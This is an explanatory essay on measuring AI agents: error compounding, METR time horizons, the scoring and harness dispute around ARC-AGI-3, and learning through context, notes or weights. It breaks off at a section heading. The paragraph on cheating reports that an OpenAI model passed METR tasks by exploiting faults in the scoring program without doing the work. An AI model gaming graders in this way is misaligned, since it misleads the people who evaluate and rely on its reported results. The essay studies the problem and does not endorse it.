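- n = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the agent can now handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks.

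Real agents can also fix their mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave an error in place, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Mistakes are easier to fix in programming, where a faulty line often produces an error message, than in a market report, where a wrong figure produces no warning.

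### When one mistake leads to another

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. To study this, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both words is 7.

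All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But by the 15th turn, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, either because the text got longer or because it contained the model's own errors.

To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse as the share of wrong answers rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. This effect probably comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals is another wrong total.

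Self-conditioning cannot explain an agent's first mistake, because there is no earlier mistake to copy. It does more harm in tasks where a single error is easy to undo, because making one error leaves the agent less likely to recover.

Reasoning models did not show the effect in this experiment. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate whether all of their earlier answers were wrong or none were. Their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the record helped ordinary models, but telling them to check their work did not completely solve the problem.

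The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words.

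Sinha and colleagues think the models that failed Apple's puzzles also knew the plan but made mistakes while carrying it out. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi better than the river crossing, where one model usually went wrong after about four moves. Their own task is also much simpler than most work, since there is only one correct plan and the model never has to choose it. But they found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks too, including GAIA.

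### How METR measures a time horizon

Few real tasks divide neatly into steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

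- P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon, where that chance is 0.8, is h × 0.25^(1/k).

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and the agent may finish them much sooner. It does not mean that the agent can do half of everything people do in four hours, because the original tasks were all in software engineering and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

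Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. If success followed the formula pⁿ, the error rate per step would have to fall by about half for each doubling.

Time horizons also depend on whether the model can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the tests from *Think Fast* to estimate that Astra's 50% horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tests. *Think Fast* had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

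### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it makes a prediction that METR's figures can test:

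- P(success) = 2^(−t/h)
- 80% horizon = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × h

The table compares the prediction with METR's results on its original set of tasks. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo's forum comments in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
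|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All three models fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. Chance could explain some of the mismatch. METR thought the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, was probably noise from having too few tasks. But the ratio is too low for every model in the table, so other causes are worth investigating.

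One possibility is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 10 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the other half. Each group follows Ord's model exactly. Across both groups, the agent has a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, which is close to the results for o3 and GPT-5.

Alternatively, some failures may have nothing to do with task length. An agent may misread the instructions at the start, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons and the rest follow a constant failure rate, the ratio drops to 0.11, almost as low as for Opus 4.5. We cannot tell from METR's results alone which explanation is right.

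The difference matters most to people who need high reliability. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have a 95% horizon of about 21 minutes, while a logistic curve through its two measured points gives about 2 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement, and a few faulty tasks could distort the part of the curve used for the second. But they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the work someone could hand over without checking. Marcus makes the same complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that there is no data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

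### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails, and it has been running out of tasks that models usually fail. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein, who works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

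The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. In January, METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. A month later, METR (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in a progress report. A preview of Claude Mythos reached a horizon of at least 16 hours that spring, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

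Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. For example, an agent may pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program without doing the work. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting such a run as a failure lowers the horizon, even though the model might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out avoids both problems but may remove mostly hard tasks, because a model may be more likely to cheat when it cannot find a proper solution. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a bigger difference than two years of progress would make at the old doubling time of seven months.

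Marcus argues that METR's tasks have reached their measurement limit only at the 50% success level and can still measure much longer horizons at 80%. He is right that the 80% horizon is more informative for the newest models. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, at most a fifth of its 50% horizon.

METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered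 none of the designs useful. Success may therefore depend on the type of work as much as on its length.

### Success rates inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents succeed less often on longer tasks in the company's own work. They complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

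These figures also fit poorly with a constant failure rate. If the typical task takes three hours in the first group and six in the second, the success rate for the second should be 0.46², or 21%, but the measured rate is 35%. The measured rate in the March figures is also higher than predicted, at 13% rather than 5%. Success again falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts.

OpenAI's results by type of task support the explanation that tasks differ in difficulty. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 25% when writing code for running models and 29% when building environments for training or testing them. The company cautions that employees may have changed what they ask of agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if employees now hand over harder work, and overstate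 it if they have learned to avoid requests that fail.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He says projections of METR's horizon to the newest models are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

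Much of this gap comes from comparing different things. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field may need only a tenth as long. The projections are also not measurements. The Mythos preview's measured 80% horizon is only about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, which is close to the difference between a generalist and an expert. But by the autumn OpenAI was using newer models, which should have done better than Mythos. Naam's evidence is good reason to distrust a prediction that today's agents can work alone on projects lasting days, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

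METR's tasks are also more forgiving than much real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: software can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent that can try again after an error will handle longer tasks than one whose errors can't be undone, such as a wrong email sent to a client. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about the wider effects of AI. That goes too far, because we can still compare a model's horizon with its predecessor's on the same tasks.

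METR has also tried measuring money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, a figure METR considers very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The agents started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone.

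### Nearly finished work

AI systems often score very low on tests of long professional work, partly because these tests require the whole result to be right. In June 2026, the best model on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 such tasks, got 3% of them fully correct. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to the OSWorld test of computer use, the best model that month fully completed 20.6% of tasks.

OpenAI reports much higher scores on OSWorld 2.0. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Sol dates from the same month as the 20.6% result, so its 65.7% was probably scored under different rules that give credit for partly completed tasks. If so, Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it finishes.

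The formula from the beginning also explains why full and partial scores differ so much. Suppose each task has five requirements, and an agent has a 73% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would score 73% with partial credit but complete only 0.73⁵, or about 21%, of the tasks in full. With 20 requirements per task, an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one would complete only about 36% of the tasks.

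In practice, the requirements are not independent, because an agent that opens the wrong file may fail all of them at once. This concentrates failures in fewer tasks and narrows the gap. A benchmark can widen the gap by adding minor requirements. Which score matters depends on the work. A report missing one of its 20 sections may still save its reader most of a day, but a tax return with one wrong entry out of 20 may have to be corrected.

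The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closer to measuring what a paying customer would accept. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judged whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but that result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

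A newer test suggests that the problem persists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities. If the task descriptions contained everything an employee would have known, this result counts against the claim that AI can do any task a person can clearly describe.

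### Are long tasks failing at random?

As with short questions, a second attempt at a long task helps only if the first failed by chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied how much of models' failure is random in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by splitting their errors into two parts:

- average squared error = bias² + variance
- incoherence = variance / average squared error

Suppose the correct total of an expense claim is 500 euros. An agent that always answers 520 has only bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that answers 480 half the time and 520 the other half averages 500, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. Both agents have the same average squared error.

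Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments, but not all. The researchers conclude that making models larger is unlikely to remove these failures, and that capable systems may fail on hard tasks more by acting erratically than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

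But incoherence can rise while a model gets better. If training lowers the squared bias from 300 to 50 and the variance from 100 to 50, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. The link with length is also hard to interpret. Models tend to reason longer about questions that are difficult for them, so the difficulty may cause both the long reasoning and the erratic answers.

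People gain more from dividing up long work when failures are random. The agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If someone splits the job into ten parts of ten steps, checks each part and has the agent redo each failed part once, the chance of finishing rises to 91%. The 91% figure assumes that the check catches every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the agent misunderstands a part in the same way each time, repeating it won't help.

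## Can systems cope with tasks unlike those they were trained on?

An agent may misunderstand a job because nothing in its training resembled it. People face unfamiliar jobs all the time. A new employee learns an office's odd filing system in a morning, and a child works out a video game without reading the instructions. If imagination is to be the only limit on AI, systems have to handle unfamiliar jobs too, because the more original an idea is, the less likely a system has been trained to carry it out.

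### Why novelty is hard to test

A question that has never appeared anywhere may still be familiar to a model, because the model may have practised the same method thousands of times with different names and numbers. Developers can also generate this practice. If software can check the answers to a type of puzzle, a model can invent more puzzles of that type, try to solve them and train on the solutions that pass. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that this process can produce millions of examples, which may cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that even a secret test set contains little that is new to the model.

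The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or on purpose, to its two earlier benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and models receive the colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but in its chain of thought the model matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the benchmark does. The model had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI puzzles in training. This doesn't show that it knew the answers to the test puzzles, but ARC Prize no longer trusts a private test set that closely resembles its public one.

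In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after five rounds and the other after 5,000. A test of skill would give them the same mark, although one learns much faster. The distinction matters for AI because a company can improve a system's skill at a given task by paying for more training.

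A fair measure of learning efficiency must also account for what the learner already knew. Someone who has played bridge for twenty years may pick up a similar card game in five rounds without being a fast learner. ARC Prize therefore wants tasks that neither the model nor its developers have prepared for. It compares the ideal test to a person walking into a testing centre without having heard of the benchmark.

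### A game without instructions

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The screen changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The models' prompt states only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

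In a game called cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to turn the container the right way and dip it to reproduce a picture in the top left corner, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains. A new player has to work out what the keys, the paint and the picture are for by experimenting. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic rules, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules.

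The designers tried to ensure that knowledge of the world would not help. The games rely only on ideas that people pick up very early, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be rotated, and that some things move towards a goal. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also had a test for whether two games were different enough. If each game can be solved by its own 400-line program, but a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar.

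ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder, and based largely on rules that do not appear in the public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and the other 55 for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, typically for about seven minutes, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two people completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though a given person will usually fail at several. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto's essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, on his blog The Algorithmic Bridge, gives a much higher figure for people, over 90%.

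### How the scoring works

Someone who presses keys at random for long enough may win a game without understanding it. ARC Prize ran a preview competition in 2025, and its two best entries did something similar, though less blindly. They explored as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. To penalise this, the benchmark counts how many actions a system needs to complete each level:

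- level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and an AI system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions, it would score 25%. The human figure is the median among testers who completed the level, for example the third best of five.

At launch, the ratio could not exceed 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize raised this cap to 1.15 in April, so a system can now score slightly more on levels where it needs fewer actions than people do, though its score for any game cannot exceed 100%.

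Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people do, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it scores a quarter of that, or 10%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as people need on a level. The system in the example above would be stopped after 50 actions and score nothing. A model that completes a level therefore scores at least about (1/5)², or 4%.

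The score depends only on actions in the game, so a model can write pages of reasoning before each move without lowering it. This means the score measures how much a system has to try out rather than how much computing it uses.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in five months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the revised rule. With the weights above, it could have reached that score by completing only the first level, either in about four of the 55 games at human efficiency or in all 55 with 3.7 times as many actions as people needed. In either case, even the best model made almost no progress beyond the introductory levels.

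The table shows later scores on the 55 private games used for commercial models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

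Claude Opus 4.8 held the record, at 1.5%, between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Alberto notes. Opus 5's result may understate its ability, because ARC Prize had time to test it only at its second-highest reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records so that the model can still use them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium to maximum. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Extra credit on those levels can make up for slower play on others, so a score of 99.9% does not mean Astra beat people on every level.

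Most of the year's progress does not depend on the choice of harness, since scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness alone.

### How models misread the games

To find out what the models were doing wrong when they scored near zero in the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played the public games. Its researchers wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common errors.

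Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the key that handled the paint by its sixth. It never inferred that it should use them together to copy the picture, and it scored zero. In another game, cn04, it found the correct way to rotate and place a shape by move 23. It then pursued the wrong goal, trying to make whole shapes overlap, and by move 60 it was following a progress bar that did not exist.

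The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about key combinations, was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit bricks. It guessed that the object in the middle might be the ball, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Comparing a new game with a familiar one is a sensible way to begin, but the models kept basing moves on the comparison even when the game did not behave as expected.

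A model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, working from the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough to win anyway. On the second level, which required matching and pushing shapes, it kept clicking on each target and never recovered. In ar25, it understood the mirrored movement on the first level and even discovered the new rule on the second, but then abandoned it for made-up rules, such as having to punch holes.

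ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 tended to have trouble settling on any. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described the mirror effect but kept considering other games instead of acting on it.

The study doesn't show how often each error occurred. It also relies on what the models wrote about their own play, and GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate test mode that asked for more explicit descriptions. Both models are now several generations old. By contrast, ARC Prize observed that Astra later turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the pieces and planning moves, which GPT-5.5 had failed to do.

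### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI thought the harness caused many of its models' failures. On 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the record, it published an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games with two settings switched on. OpenAI explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

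The official harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, so at one character per square, the record could hold at most about 42 screens, a serious handicap in a game that may take hundreds of moves. One of OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning, and the other summarized old messages instead of deleting them, which OpenAI calls compaction.

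With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, roughly the tripling that OpenAI reported. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game from the beginning at every move. Sol's official score of 7.8% is for the private games, which are harder, so comparing it with 38.3% would overstate the improvement.

The same confusion affects the claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that Sol had overtaken Opus 5. Opus 5's 30.2% is also for the private games. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's score on those games by 2.9, Sol would have scored about 22%, still lower than Opus 5. This is only a rough guess, because OpenAI published no result with the settings on the private games.

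ARC Prize originally held, with good reason, that a general intelligence should not need outside help with a new task. It released a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, to show that scores on those games are meaningless. It also paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University, which lets a model run Python code to search its record of the game, raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

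The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes from this that Opus 4.6 could read the screens well enough to play, because otherwise no harness could have brought it to 97.1%. It also concludes that success with a specially built harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the paper does not list TR87 among the three games the researchers targeted. If they had not seen TR87 either, their harness carried over to one new game and failed on another.

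Chollet replied to OpenAI that a harness is not allowed if someone made it for the benchmark or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. General settings are "fair game", in the words of The Decoder's summary, if the company did not develop them for the benchmark and every customer can use them. He conceded that letting each company choose its own settings raises "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

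This seems a reasonable solution. The two settings contain no information about the games, and customers already get them in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize also compares the models with human testers, who could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier. The score with the adapter is therefore a better measure of what a person can get from the system. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, though even that is not certain. The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

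Astra's results suggest that memory and reasoning effort can partly substitute for each other.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Higher effort makes almost no difference with the adapter but helps a lot without it, probably because the model then has to reconstruct its earlier reasoning at every move.

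OpenAI's argument also casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's error analysis. If the harness discarded GPT-5.5's reasoning after each move, that would help explain why the model kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. Poor memory is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's errors, since that model held on to its theories for too long.

### Do the gains carry over to other unfamiliar tasks?

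The private games were new to Astra and Opus 5, but the models' developers had known for months what such games look like. ARC Prize had released three similar games in July 2025 and more in March 2026. A company could have trained its models on many games like these even if the private ones never leaked, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the two earlier benchmarks. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by giving the private games different rules, but a model could still learn general strategies from the practice, such as testing every key first.

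The best way to find out is to test the same models on other unfamiliar games, such as Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 had scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 and well above Anthropic's Fable models, which scored roughly 20%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

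In one Witness game built from common puzzle elements, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined its rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are what we would expect if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games of this type. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and Witness cannot show what the training data contained.

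Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A puzzle with common elements may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

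Both accept that some of the improvement carried over, but they disagree about how much. The large difference between the two benchmarks suggests that ARC-AGI-3 overstated Opus 5's improvement at unfamiliar games in general, whether because of targeted training or for some other reason. Ning expects models to handle a wider range of puzzles as researchers add more unusual cases. He compares this to programming, where models first mastered simple benchmarks, then competitions, and now work as coding agents. If he is right, models gain new abilities largely because developers keep extending what they train for, and they would still struggle with a task that no developer had anticipated.

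A much smaller test also found a gain outside ARC-AGI-3. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* describes a text adventure written to test models. The main obstacle is a rotating room with only two openings. To get through it, the player has to find a handle, fit it to a crank in another room, and turn the crank until the openings line up with the right doors. In June, agents using models up to Opus 4.8 still struggled badly with this puzzle. In August, an agent using Opus 5 completed the game for the first time, according to *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. The game has only ten rooms, and one win could be partly due to luck or the harness. But the game has no coloured grids, so practice with the ARC-AGI-3 format alone is unlikely to explain the win.

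In another example cited by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so the model could have learned a good deal from writing about the original.

### What the games leave out

Astra's result is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have seen. A model that only retrieved solutions could not have completed nearly all of 55 private games whose rules nobody had described to it. In one respect these games are harder than the strong claim requires, because the claim concerns tasks that a person can clearly describe. ARC-AGI-3 is no longer a counterexample to that claim, at least for a model with the adapter.

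But these unfamiliar games are still predictable. ARC Prize emphasises that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed, and it does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so one test can be enough to show what the key does. Suppose instead that an office booking system rejects one valid request in five because of technical faults. An agent whose request fails twice can't conclude that it has broken a rule, because two valid requests in a row will both fail 4% of the time. The games also show when a level is complete and often let the player undo a mistake, which much office work does not.

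ARC Prize argued in May that agents doing real work would meet the same difficulties as in its games when they had to use unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools. If so, a model that had mastered the games should have become much better at that work. Astra may well have improved that much, but it was still far from reliable. In November, two months after its near-perfect score on the games, it failed 37.5% of single attempts at the everyday tasks in Koc and colleagues' ShellBench. Most of those tasks were probably more familiar to it than the games.

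Efficiency measured in actions also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or between $13 and $21 per game. Astra therefore cost roughly 20 times as much per game as the testers, although prices for a given level of AI performance may fall.

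ARC-AGI-3 supports the weaker version of the forecast that systems will soon pass any test people can devise, but counts against the stronger one. Scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in just over five months, less time than any of the rises on the seven benchmarks discussed earlier. But when the test was new, the best models could hardly play. ARC Prize chose the games mainly by whether people could solve them, so a deliberate search for model failures is a less likely explanation for the low early scores than it is for some other benchmarks. The harness may explain part of the low early scores, but nobody has published scores for the March models with the adapter.

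ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

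## Do systems get better at a task by practising it?

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules within a single game. Most jobs also require people to improve over months of similar work, and employers put up with slow beginners because they expect them to get faster. Practice matters too because a lot of skilled work is hard to describe as clearly as the strong claim requires, and people learn it by doing.

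### Context, notes and weights

Suppose an agent books meetings for an office, and one manager turns down every meeting before ten o'clock. The agent could keep this lesson in its context, in its notes or in its weights.

A model's context is the text it can use to produce its next token, including its instructions, the conversation and the results from its tools. After the manager's second refusal, the model can pick up the pattern from its context and stop proposing early meetings. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes effect immediately, and the context keeps the exact wording of both refusals. However, the context of the leading models holds only about a million tokens, and a new session normally starts with an empty context.

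Notes last longer, because an agent that writes "no meetings before ten" in a file can read it in every later session. But a note contains only what the model identified as worth recording, and rereading it takes up space in the context window. A wrong note can cause errors in every session that uses it.

Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly the units of a neural network influence one another. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no context and can include skills that nobody could write down in a note. But ordinary use does not change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust them in large batches before release, and that praising a model in a chat has no effect on them. Updating the weights after every session would be risky, because training a network on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers first observed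 this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

### How to tell learning from ability

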